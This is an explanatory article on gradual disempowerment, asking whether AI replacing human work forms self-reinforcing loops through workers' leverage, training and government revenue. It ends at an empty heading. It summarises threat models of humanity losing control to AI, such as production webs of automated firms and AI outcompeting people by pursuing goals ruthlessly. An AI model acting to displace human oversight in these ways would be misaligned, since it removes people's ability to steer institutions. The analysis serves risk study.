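# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in the decline of human influence relative to AI

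## What makes a decline in human influence self-reinforcing

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over economies, governments and culture as AI replaces human work and judgment in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. Each replacement may make sense for the firm, agency or household that makes it, and no AI system has to deceive anyone or disobey an instruction. The name dates from a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. In the July version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe. "Human influence" in this debate means people's ability to shape what economies, governments and culture produce, compared with that of AI systems and AI-run institutions.

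A decline in human influence is self-reinforcing if each loss of influence makes further loss more likely. A small initial decline can then grow much larger, and removing its original cause may not end it. Without this feedback, the decline is only as large as an outside force makes it, and it stops when that force stops. Whether a decline is self-reinforcing depends on the particular chain of cause and effect, and writers often use "feedback loop" for chains that don't lead back to further loss of influence.

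### The argument in six claims

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, restates the argument in *Gradual disempowerment* as six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are roughly aligned with human interests.
2. Several things maintain this rough alignment: voting, consumer demand, and the systems' reliance on human labor and thinking.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will be less aligned with human interests.
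4. AI may outcompete people for key roles, partly because it can pursue its instructions more ruthlessly, and this may weaken the alignment further.
5. When one system drifts away from human interests, others become likelier to drift too. Powerful companies, for instance, have long swayed governments.
6. People could therefore lose influence step by step, perhaps permanently. In the extreme case they could die out.

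The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. Voting and shopping are explicit controls, which people use on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues add an implicit kind of alignment, which arises because institutions can't function without people. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy, educated and in work, whatever its officials think of them. Commanders of human soldiers have to worry about whether they will obey. In an interview for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit said that states need citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight. If AI did the work and the fighting, people could still vote, but they would have less leverage to back up their votes.

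The first claim is the loosest of the six. 80,000 Hours concedes that societal systems also produce wars and pollution, and bases its case on the long growth of population, wealth and lifespan. But feedback depends much less on how good the present alignment is than on how much of it comes from institutions' need for people, rather than from law, habit and moral belief, which might outlast that need. Pensioners are an awkward case for the theory because few of them work or serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. But they vote, and they live under institutions that other people's labor still sustains, so their example can't show what would happen if nobody's labor were needed.

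In 80,000 Hours' scenario, the early adopters experience no loss at first. A financial firm's AI traders beat human ones, a politician's AI advisers win elections, and rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of this is. Its reasons for doubt include that advanced AI might itself help people deal with the problem, and that the resulting future might be about as good as the alternatives.

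People's loss of influence can be relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment is a fall in their share of the influence over what happens. Absolute disempowerment is a fall in what they can secure for themselves, including basics such as food, water and safety. The two can move in opposite directions. If an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 and the amount people direct rises from 90 units to 200, their share falls from 90% to 20% even though they command more than twice as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome like this, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in civilization's direction. People might not resist such a relative loss, partly because it could be comfortable for a long time. It becomes an absolute loss if their remaining share is too small to protect the land, water and energy they live on from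 other uses.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe, "going out with a whimper". Machine learning works by trial and error on goals that someone can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. It helps much less with what people care about, such as whether crime has fallen. As optimization of the measurable goals gets stronger, human reasoning has less influence by comparison. Christiano expects people to correct the measures and restrict abuses for a while, until this work becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning and people hand it to more trial and error.

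A year later, Critch and Krueger (2020) described an economic version of this worry in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They imagined autonomous corporations spreading from finance and logistics into mining, drilling and forestry. If some combination of these corporations could sustain and expand an economy entirely without people, humanity would lose its trade leverage over them, because it would have nothing to withhold that they needed. Critch and Krueger trace the idea to a 1951 essay by Alan Turing.

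Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story about the same possibility in *TASRA*. Companies adopt AI "management assistants", managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and firms that insist on human staff can't match the prices of those that don't. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing begin to trade with one another, until they can operate together without outside input. Critch and Russell call this a production web. Its companies have no commercial reason to protect people, and they deplete farmland, drinking water and even atmospheric oxygen too gradually for anyone to organize against the harm.

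Critch and Russell also call the web a "closed loop", which can be confused with a self-reinforcing loop. A group of suppliers is closed if it needs nothing from outside, whereas a self-reinforcing loop is a circular chain of causes. An economy could have either one without the other.

### Pressure, loop and ratchet

The precise terms for describing feedback loops come from system dynamics, a method for modeling how things change when their effects act back on their causes. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines a feedback loop as a closed sequence of variables and causal links. A link is positive if the second variable moves in the same direction as the first, and negative if it moves in the opposite direction. If the product of the signs around the loop is positive, the loop is reinforcing and strengthens a change already under way. If the product is negative, the loop is balancing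 and counteracts the change.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an essay on how complex systems fail, gives the simple example of a city falling under the control of organized crime. As the gang gains power, it weakens the police and witnesses by bribing some and frightening others (a negative link). Weaker police and witnesses let the gang gain more power (also a negative link). Two negatives multiply to a positive, so the loop is reinforcing. If voters grow angry as crime rises and elect a mayor who brings in outside investigators, they create a second loop in which crime raises anger, anger raises enforcement, and enforcement lowers crime. This loop is balancing because it has only one negative link.

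In a self-reinforcing loop, a loss of human influence relative to AI sets off a chain of events that causes further loss. In a balancing loop, the loss sets off a response that reduces or reverses it, such as a protest movement that wins limits on automation. Both loops can affect the same people at the same time.

Competition alone doesn't make the decline in human influence self-reinforcing. CBS News illustrates gradual disempowerment with a hammer factory whose owner likes the staff and wants to keep them. A competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner has to follow or close. Each firm's switch pushes the next firm to switch, but any cheaper method, such as a better steam hammer, would spread in the same way. The workers lose influence as a result, but that loss doesn't help cause the next replacement. In Ford's terms, the competitive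 pressure is exogenous, meaning that it affects the system without being affected by it.

The hammer story becomes a loop only if the workers' loss in turn speeds up replacement. For example, the dismissed workers might have less money and weaker unions, and so fail to win a law that would have slowed the robots' arrival at the next factory. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim, and the factory's price problem is not evidence for it.

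A ratchet prevents a change from being reversed but doesn't push it further. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) uses the term for irreversibility in general and gives the standard example from economics, wages that rise with inflation but don't fall when prices do. Digital infrastructure can be similarly hard to reverse once dismantling it looks too expensive. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, points out that doing and undoing something can take very different lengths of time. For example, the nuclear powers made more than 250 tons of weapons-grade plutonium in the 50 years of the Cold War, and its half-life is about 24,000 years. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold" for human skill, past which rebuilding lost expertise would cost so much more than using the AI that no institution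 could justify the expense. Sahoo leaves the location of the threshold as an open research question.

A steady outside pressure and a ratchet can together reduce human influence to zero without a feedback loop, so a long, one-way decline is weaker evidence of a loop than it seems. A clearer way to tell the mechanisms apart is to ask what would happen to human influence if the outside pressure stopped, for example because AI stopped improving and firms had finished adopting existing AI.

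| Mechanism | What causes the next loss | If the outside pressure stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pressure | The pressure itself | The decline stops |
| Ratchet | Nothing; it only prevents recovery | The decline stops and the earlier losses stay |
| Self-reinforcing loop | The previous loss | The decline continues for a time, or indefinitely |
| Balancing loop | Nothing; the previous loss prompts a response | Some or all of the loss is undone |

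Nobody can run that experiment, and checking whether the decline is speeding up is an unreliable substitute, because the pressure to automate may be increasing too. If AI helps to build better AI, firms will have stronger reasons to automate every year, and human influence could fall faster and faster even if earlier losses don't cause later ones. To identify a self-reinforcing loop, we have to determine whether the loss of influence itself raises the rate of further loss, and through which links. That means asking whether the next replacement would have come more slowly if the people who had just lost their roles had somehow kept their influence. In the hammer story, as CBS News tells it, the next replacement would not have come more slowly.

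Critch and Russell name two competitive pressures behind the handover of control in the production web, a fictional scenario, and only the second seems to pass the test for a loop. The first is that companies automate to operate more quickly, which is an outside pressure. The second is that companies prefer to deal with other fully automated companies, because those deals close faster. This pressure grows as companies remove their human decision-makers, because each removal makes the remaining human managers a bigger handicap to their own firms.

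*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as a "compounding accumulation" of local and often rational delegations. The phrase shows how easy it is to confuse accumulating with compounding. Delegations can accumulate even if they are independent of each other, but they compound only if earlier ones make later ones more likely.

*Disempowerment spirals* offers the most general candidate for the link that would complete the feedback loop. It asks why people don't just stop something once it gets bad enough, and proposes that some threats damage the capacity to respond: the ability to notice the problem and reason about it, to act, or to coordinate with others. HIV does this to the immune system, and a cult does it by cutting members off from friends who might help them leave. The essay acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential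 risks work this way. By the same logic, a loss of influence to AI is self-reinforcing if it also weakens people's means of slowing the next loss.

### Loop gain

A loop can be real and still too weak to matter. Loop gain, written *g*, measures its strength: it is the further loss that one pass around the loop produces, as a fraction of the loss that started it. Say that people lose 1 point of influence and the gain is 0.5. The first pass costs another 0.5 points, the second 0.25, the third 0.125, and so on. The total *T* consists of the original point plus *g* times the total, since every bit of loss, early or late, causes *g* times itself in further loss. So *T* = 1 + *gT*, which gives

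*T* = 1/(1 − *g*).

| Loop gain *g* | Total after 1 pass | Total after 5 passes | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.69 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.69 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 6 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.72 | no limit |

Climate scientists use the same formula. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, calls *g* the feedback factor and reserves "gain" for the total multiplier. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by roughly 1.2°C if nothing else in the climate responded. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and in climate models this and other feedbacks have a combined factor of about 0.65. Dividing 1.2 by 0.35 (1 − 0.65) gives about 3.4°C. The warming stops there, at nearly three times what it would be without feedbacks. Roe calls it a common misconception that a positive feedback must run away.

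A gain below 1 is therefore the simplest reason why a self-reinforcing decline can level off. Another is that the gain can change. A loop's gain might be 1.2 on the first pass, then 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and finally zero, because the easiest replacements come first and later ones meet more resistance. The total loss would be only about 4.1 points, even though the loop starts above the runaway level. Ford's glossary describes the general pattern as a shift in dominance from a reinforcing loop to a balancing one, which produces an S-shaped curve, fast at first and flat at the end. If the gain stays at 1 or more, the formula no longer applies. Roe notes that real systems can't grow without end, so some process missing from the model must eventually bring a new equilibrium. That offers little reassurance about human influence, because one possible equilibrium is a state in which people have none left.

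*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, an economics paper from March 2026, models a loop in which a fall in workers' share of income reduces demand, which leads to further displacement of workers. AI also creates new tasks that need people, and if these appear quickly enough, labor's share never falls. If AI advances faster than a critical rate, the loop overwhelms the new tasks and labor's share reaches zero in finite time unless governments intervene. The outcome therefore depends on how strong the loop is relative to the creation of new tasks. The paper cites a historical record in which new tasks have roughly offset automation, but that record comes from a period when machines could do far less.

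The gain can also rise as a decline goes on. If each loss weakens people's capacity to respond, a loop's gain might start at 0.6 and rise past 1. Passing 1 is one way to read the "critical threshold" in *Disempowerment spirals*, the point after which an actor can no longer regain control without outside help. The essay stresses that this point typically comes well before the actor has lost everything, so people could cross it while they still held a good deal of power.

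### Delays and the problem of units

The formula gives the size of the eventual loss but not how long it takes, which depends on the delay in each link. With a gain of 0.9, the total passes nine-tenths of its final value after 21 passes. That takes less than two years if each pass takes a month, because firms are reacting to each other's software, but 105 years if each pass takes five years, because it runs through elections and legislation. A weaker loop settles in fewer passes, with only three needed at a gain of 0.5. Roe derives the same relation for physical systems, where stronger positive feedback means a slower approach to equilibrium. A decline that lasts for decades may therefore be caused by a strong loop with long delays, and a slow start doesn't prove that the loop is weak. Early totals can also be similar for loops with very different outcomes. In the table, the total after one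 pass is 1.9 points for a loop that will level off and 2.1 for one that won't.

Delays in balancing loops matter just as much. Suppose a loop with a gain of 0.9 completes a pass every year, while the public takes five years to notice and pass a law. By then, an initial loss of 1 point has grown to nearly 4.7. If a ratchet is also at work, the law may stop the decline without recovering any of the lost influence. Sterman reports that people commonly ignore time delays, even when told that the delays exist and how long they are. People also struggle with simple accumulation. When researchers gave graduate students at an elite business school the flows of water into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the water level over time, the average score was 46%.

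Influence does not come in points, although all of these numbers depend on treating it as if it did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand, since any score depends on a judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) notes that no widely accepted metrics for the erosion exist. Even in climate science, where temperature has an agreed unit, Roe warns against directly comparing feedbacks calculated from different baselines. A feedback gain for wages and one for voting power would have different units as well as different baselines.

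Uncertainty about the gain also matters more the stronger the loop is. An error of 0.1 either way around a gain of 0.5 puts the total loss between 1.7 and 2.5 points, while the same error around 0.85 puts it between 4 and 20. So an estimate that one loop has a gain of 0.6 and another 0.7 would mean very little, and for any loop whose gain might be near 1, nobody can currently say whether it is above or below 1. Rougher judgments are still possible, such as whether a pass around the loop takes months or decades and whether there is evidence for every link. Checking the links doesn't require a unit of measurement, because a loop with a missing link has a gain of zero on any scale.

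## Workers' loss of bargaining power

Replacing workers becomes a self-reinforcing process only if their loss helps to bring about the next replacement. Two chains of causes might have that effect. One runs through leverage, the ability to obtain something by threatening to withhold what another party needs:

1. Employers need people less.
2. A threat to withhold work therefore costs employers less.
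3. Workers lose pay, and they lose some of their say over workplaces and public policy.
4. Automation meets less resistance, so employers replace more people and need the rest even less.

The other chain involves training. If people and firms expect AI to take over some kind of work, they spend less on learning and teaching it. Skilled people then become harder to find, which makes AI more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and they think it can speed up the move away from human skill before AI can do the work.

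### What a strike costs an employer

AI can reduce workers' leverage before it replaces any of them. Suppose a firm loses $1 million for every day that a strike shuts it down. A ten-day strike would cost it $10 million, so it would be worth conceding up to that much to avoid one. If AI could keep 80% of the business running, the same strike would cost $2 million. The workers would have lost four-fifths of their leverage, even though the firm still employed them all.

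Partial automation can also increase some workers' bargaining power. If AI does nine-tenths of a firm's tasks and the last tenth is essential, the few people who do that tenth can still stop the firm from operating. Each of them has more leverage than before, and the firm can afford to pay them well, but the people who used to do the other nine-tenths have no leverage. Whether workers as a group gain or lose depends on how many can move into the work that AI can't do.

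### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model this for an entire economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, work consists of many small tasks of different complexity, and machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. In tasks that machines can do, a unit of capital is as productive as a unit of labor.

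Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor. Labor is scarce, and earns more than the same amount of capital, as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

The right-hand side is the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks that still need people. If an economy has equal amounts of capital and labor, labor stops being scarce once machines can do half of the tasks. If it has ten times as much capital as labor, labor stops being scarce once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%.

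Early automation raises wages because plentiful machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later automation crowds workers into a shrinking set of tasks, and wages fall. The shift from rising to falling wages can be abrupt. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per unit of labor, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do around 83%, wages drop by about 85%, even though some tasks still require people.

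That example holds the capital stock fixed. In practice, automation raises the return on capital, people invest more, and the extra capital makes labor scarcer again. So wages depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
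| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail still needs people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The dates come from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 20 and 5 years, for instance, are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The order of events is more informative. Output in the baseline AGI scenario eventually grows by 18% a year, so wages collapse in a booming economy. Because wages rise first, years of good pay don't show that an economy is on the business-as-usual path.

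Korinek and Suh's model takes the pace of automation as given, so wages fall because machines improve, but lower wages don't make machines improve faster. The model therefore supports the idea that automation can destroy workers' leverage, but it provides no evidence that this loss of leverage leads to further losses.

The model does include a limit on how far machines replace workers. Once labor is no longer scarce, pay falls until a person costs no more than the machine that could do the same work. Employers then hire people even for tasks that machines can do, and nobody is out of work. But workers still lose bargaining power, because an employer who can get a machine for the same price loses nothing when a worker walks out. If machines kept getting cheaper, pay could also fall below what people need to live on before the replacement stopped.

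In one extension of the model, society reserves some jobs for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep labor scarce and wages growing. Slowing automation can also benefit workers considerably, but it sacrifices a growing amount of output. Both measures are political choices. If workers lose their say over policy along with their pay, they also lose the means of making these choices, and their loss of bargaining power would then reinforce itself.

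### Did leverage win workers the vote?

The leverage chain assumes that ordinary people's political influence rests partly on what they can withhold or disrupt. The spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe is a good test of this, because it's odd that rich elites gave power to a poorer majority who would want to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did it to prevent revolution. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced a reform bill in 1831, after years of riots, he told parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". More riots preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency.

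Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains why elites gave people votes instead of just money. In the model, the poor can threaten a revolution only at certain times, say one year in ten. They know that an elite that keeps power will share its wealth only in that year, so they reject a promise of money. The vote lets them set taxes every year, including years when they can't threaten a revolution. But if the threat is almost constant, elites can keep power and prevent a revolution with money alone, because the threat forces them to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had a strong labor movement and Europe's largest left-wing party, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

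In this account, leverage comes from the power to revolt rather than the power to strike. Trade unions mattered little in Britain and France at the time. This weakens the parallel with AI, because people who lose their jobs can still riot and may have more reason to. A sharp economic downturn, for example, helped cause the unrest before the 1867 act.

Other research offers partial support. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, use revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure how threatened European elites felt between 1820 and 1938, and find that the threat was correlated with extensions of the vote. They also find some evidence that war led to reform, which fits the idea that states make concessions when they need soldiers. *Who Revolts?*, which covers opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006, finds that movements dominated by industrial workers were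 more likely to end in democracy, a result much more robust than the one for middle-class movements. AI would remove industrial workers' ability to stop production, but not their other advantage, which was that living close together in cities made it easier to organize.

So leverage probably helped produce political rights, although that leverage was broader than employers' need for labor. It's less clear that the rights need leverage to survive. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, because excluding people is difficult once they have formed parties. But their own historical account includes France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 and then took the vote away from 2.8 million men with new restrictions in 1850. France was a very young democracy then, so its example is weak evidence about countries where parties, courts and habits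 of voting are a century old or more.

If the model is right, workers who expect to lose their leverage may benefit more from winning legal rights than pay rises, because a legal right may outlast the threat that won it and a pay rise would not. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, workers would have to secure such rights while wages were still rising, when they might see little need for them.

### Pay in 2026

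American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. This percentage, one measure of the labor share, peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half. Before-tax corporate profits, meanwhile, reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

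The leverage chain predicts a falling labor share, and Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute told the Journal that the main cause of the decline is workers' lack of leverage. But the decline began decades before modern AI and has many possible causes, including cheap imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms with few employees. Google's parent Alphabet, for example, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff.

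Part of the decline in labor's share of income is an accounting effect. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein cites an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline comes from business owners who changed their firms' legal form to save tax, so that what used to count as their pay now counts as profit. Bernstein still finds the rest worrying because it continued while unemployment was low. In most earlier business cycles, low unemployment gave workers more bargaining power and a larger share.

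In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), New York Fed economists see the recent fall as less unusual because it resembles the pattern of earlier recoveries. They also find that it happened within industries, rather than because activity moved to industries that spend less of their income on labor. But they divide the economy into only fourteen sectors, so their method would count a shift of business from ordinary firms to highly profitable ones in the same sector as a change within the industry.

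AI may still be contributing. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the Journal that AI could already be lowering the labor share, even if it hasn't noticeably reduced the number of jobs, because it can do some tasks that highly paid people have usually done. A computer science graduate might still find work, but at a lower salary than expected. If so, AI is reducing workers' leverage without dismissals, as the strike example suggests. But nobody has yet separated this effect from the others, so AI's contribution to the 49.6% figure is unknown.

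Skeptics doubt that labor's share of income will fall much further. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023 (on a different measure) and that displaced workers have repeatedly moved into new occupations. This is decent evidence about past technologies, but it can't distinguish between Korinek and Suh's scenarios, because labor also does well at first in their baseline AGI scenario. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues more narrowly that a falling labor share may settle well above zero. Workers would then keep some leverage, though perhaps much less than they have now.

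### Training for work that AI may take over

Recent hiring data are more relevant to the training chain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two labor-market research organizations, that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off.

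The researchers warn that higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Their figures for junior jobs are a little more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. But technology firms use a lot of AI and also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate AI's effect.

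Earlier drops are harder to attribute to AI's abilities. Entry-level postings in New York fell by roughly 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). AI could do much less of a junior employee's work then than it can now, so either employers were acting on expectations about AI or something else caused most of the fall.

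There is some direct evidence that expectations matter. NPower, a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, held four roundtables with employers and the Burning Glass Institute in November 2025 (NPower, 2026). The employers weren't yet replacing junior workers with AI, but they were hedging. They didn't know which roles AI would change, and they had fewer middle managers to coach newcomers. Four roundtables are a small sample, and NPower has an interest in the subject, but the employers' behavior matches what Kulveit and colleagues predicted.

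The same reasoning applies to a person choosing what to study. Suppose that a course costs $40,000 and raises its graduates' pay by $10,000 a year, and ignore interest and retirement. The expected gain depends on the yearly chance that AI makes the skill worthless:

| Yearly chance that the skill loses its value | Expected extra pay | Worth the $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90,000 | Yes |
| 20% | $40,000 | Breaks even |
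| 30% | About $23,000 | No |

A modest change in expectations can stop people from training, whether or not the expectations are correct. If enough of them stop, experienced workers become scarce a few years later and their pay goes up. AI then looks cheaper by comparison, firms invest more in it, and the next group of students has even less reason to enroll, all without any political change.

But scarcity also slows this loop. It raises pay, which attracts students, and it gives those who already have the skill more leverage. Labor shortages usually end this way. In the example, a 30% yearly risk stops deterring people once the course adds about $17,000 a year to their pay instead of $10,000. The effect is weaker if people expect AI to arrive soon, since a high salary today is a poor reason to begin five years of training for a job that may not exist by then. It's also slow, because a firm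 that changes its mind can't hire people with five years' experience if nobody hired them five years ago.

### Does automation meet less resistance?

Workers' loss of bargaining power is self-reinforcing only if they can slow automation while they have influence and slow it less after they lose it. Two American unions showed in 2025 that some workers can slow automation. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, who had closed their ports for three days in October 2024, ratified a six-year contract that raises pay by 62% and restricts port automation (much of it cranes and other machinery rather than AI). Video game performers in the union SAG-AFTRA struck for almost eleven months over AI. Their contract requires companies to obtain consent before using a digital replica, an AI copy of a performer's voice or likeness.

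The performers also won the right to suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't keep production going by generating new material with replicas of the strikers' voices. This protects the union's leverage, including its ability to bargain over AI in the future.

Both unions negotiated while employers still needed their members, so the contracts don't show what workers could win once that need had gone. If anything, they support the leverage chain, because dockworkers who could no longer shut a port would probably get weaker limits on automation at the next negotiation. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, however. In a typical office, staff have no formal say over new software, so their loss of leverage removes very little resistance.

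Lower pay also complicates the chain, because workers with less leverage accept lower wages, which makes replacing them less profitable. A union that wins a large raise, such as the dockworkers' 62%, gives the employer a stronger reason to automate, so it might want limits on automation in the same contract. For workers without such limits, losing leverage could even slow their replacement, depending on how fast AI's costs fall compared with their wages.

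People who lose their jobs lose some of their means of resisting, but they have more reason to resist and can still vote. According to Hindustan Times, anger over pay that lagged behind inflation helped the Democrats to big wins in the November 2026 midterm elections. Jason Draho of UBS, a bank, expects politics to "push back" if labor's share continues to fall sharply. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that after the elections the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called on the new Congress to build an economy that works for working people.

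It is uncertain how much people can achieve by voting if they have no other leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson connect the wider franchise in Britain with a rise in taxes from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But Aidt, Winer and Zhang, in *Franchise extension and fiscal structure in the United Kingdom 1820-1913*, find no compelling evidence that it led to redistribution in the period they examine. The way jobs are lost may also matter. Workers laid off when a factory closes know when they lost their jobs and who employed them, and they share a grievance, whereas people who were never hired have none of these and may not know that AI had anything to do with it.

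The leverage chain therefore seems to form a loop in some workplaces but not others. At a port or a game studio, workers who kept their influence would slow the next round of automation. In most private offices, workers could slow it only by changing the law. That takes years, and angry voters without jobs might also achieve it. Across the US economy, the loop gain is probably well below 1 now, and most of the pressure on workers comes from better AI and from competition. That could change if losing economic leverage began to weaken people's political rights, but there is little sign so far that AI has had this effect.

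The training chain may be the stronger of the two because it has fewer steps and doesn't depend on politics. The evidence covers only its first step, in which employers who are unsure about AI hire fewer beginners. The chain will continue only if these employers buy more AI, rather than training people again, when they run short of experienced staff.

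## Governments' dependence on revenue from AI

Office workers who can't strike against automation can still vote for laws that slow it. How much their votes achieve may depend on what else their government needs from them, above all money. If AI changes who pays for the government, it could also change whom the government listens to. This is the idea behind a proposed fiscal loop:

1. AI earns a growing share of national income, and people's wages make up a shrinking share.
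2. Governments collect less of their revenue from wages and more from AI profits.
3. Governments therefore need citizens less and AI firms more.
4. They protect those firms and pay less attention to citizens.
5. AI firms grow faster than they otherwise would, and AI's share of income rises further.

Kulveit and colleagues describe most of this chain and make a similar claim about the use of force. With automated police and weapons, a government would no longer have to worry that its forces might disobey or stand aside during a revolt, and AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they began. Citizens would then lose the ability to threaten revolt as well as their value as taxpayers.

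### What citizens could withhold

Suppose a government has an annual budget of $100 billion, of which $70 billion comes from taxes on citizens' wages and spending and $30 billion comes from AI firms. If citizens withdrew a tenth of their contribution by working less, emigrating or evading tax, the government would lose 7% of its budget. If citizens contributed only $30 billion and AI firms the rest, withdrawing a tenth would cost the government 3%.

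| Who withdraws a tenth | Loss when citizens supply 70% | Loss when citizens supply 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| AI firms | $3 billion | $7 billion |

Citizens can lose this leverage even if they pay as much tax as before. If AI profits raised the budget to $233 billion while citizens kept paying $70 billion, their share would fall to 30%, and a tenth of their taxes would be only 3% of the budget.

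Firms could also carry out such a threat more easily than individuals, since millions of people have to act together to withdraw a tenth of their taxes. If five equally large AI firms supplied $70 billion, one firm leaving would cost the government $14 billion.

In practice, people seldom threaten to withhold tax on this scale, and employers deduct much of it before anyone can refuse to pay. Paying tax gives people influence mostly in a less visible way, because the government has an interest in keeping its taxpayers productive.

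### When wages can't fund the state

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, works out what could replace this revenue if AI took over most paid work.

They first calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. Let *s* be labor's share of output and ε the elasticity of labor supply, a measure of how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. The maximum revenue, as a share of output, is

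*s*/(1 + ε*s*).

The formula reflects two limits. A wage tax can't take more than workers earn, and a high rate reduces how much they work. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most about 46% of output when labor earns 60% of output, and about 18% when labor earns 20%. American governments at all levels together now collect about 25% of output in tax. With the same ε, wage taxes alone couldn't raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29%, even at a tax rate of nearly 90%.

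Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption if people earn little but still do most of the consuming. A constant tax on purchases has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25% tax on purchases reduces what people can buy by a fifth, whether they are spending wages or savings. The tax therefore continues to raise money after wages disappear, and it doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Replacing all US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%. One form of consumption tax would be a tax on AI services sold to consumers, such as a "token tax" on generated text.

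Citizens would then still be paying for their government, but their leverage would depend on where their money came from. Suppose the government taxes AI firms, gives each person $1,000 a month and adds a 37.5% tax to the price of what they buy. If a recipient spends the whole payment, the government gets about $273 back. She pays tax, but the government would have more money if she left the country. Someone who lives on savings or shares would have more leverage, since the government wouldn't be funding her spending.

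### Taxing AI as a harvest

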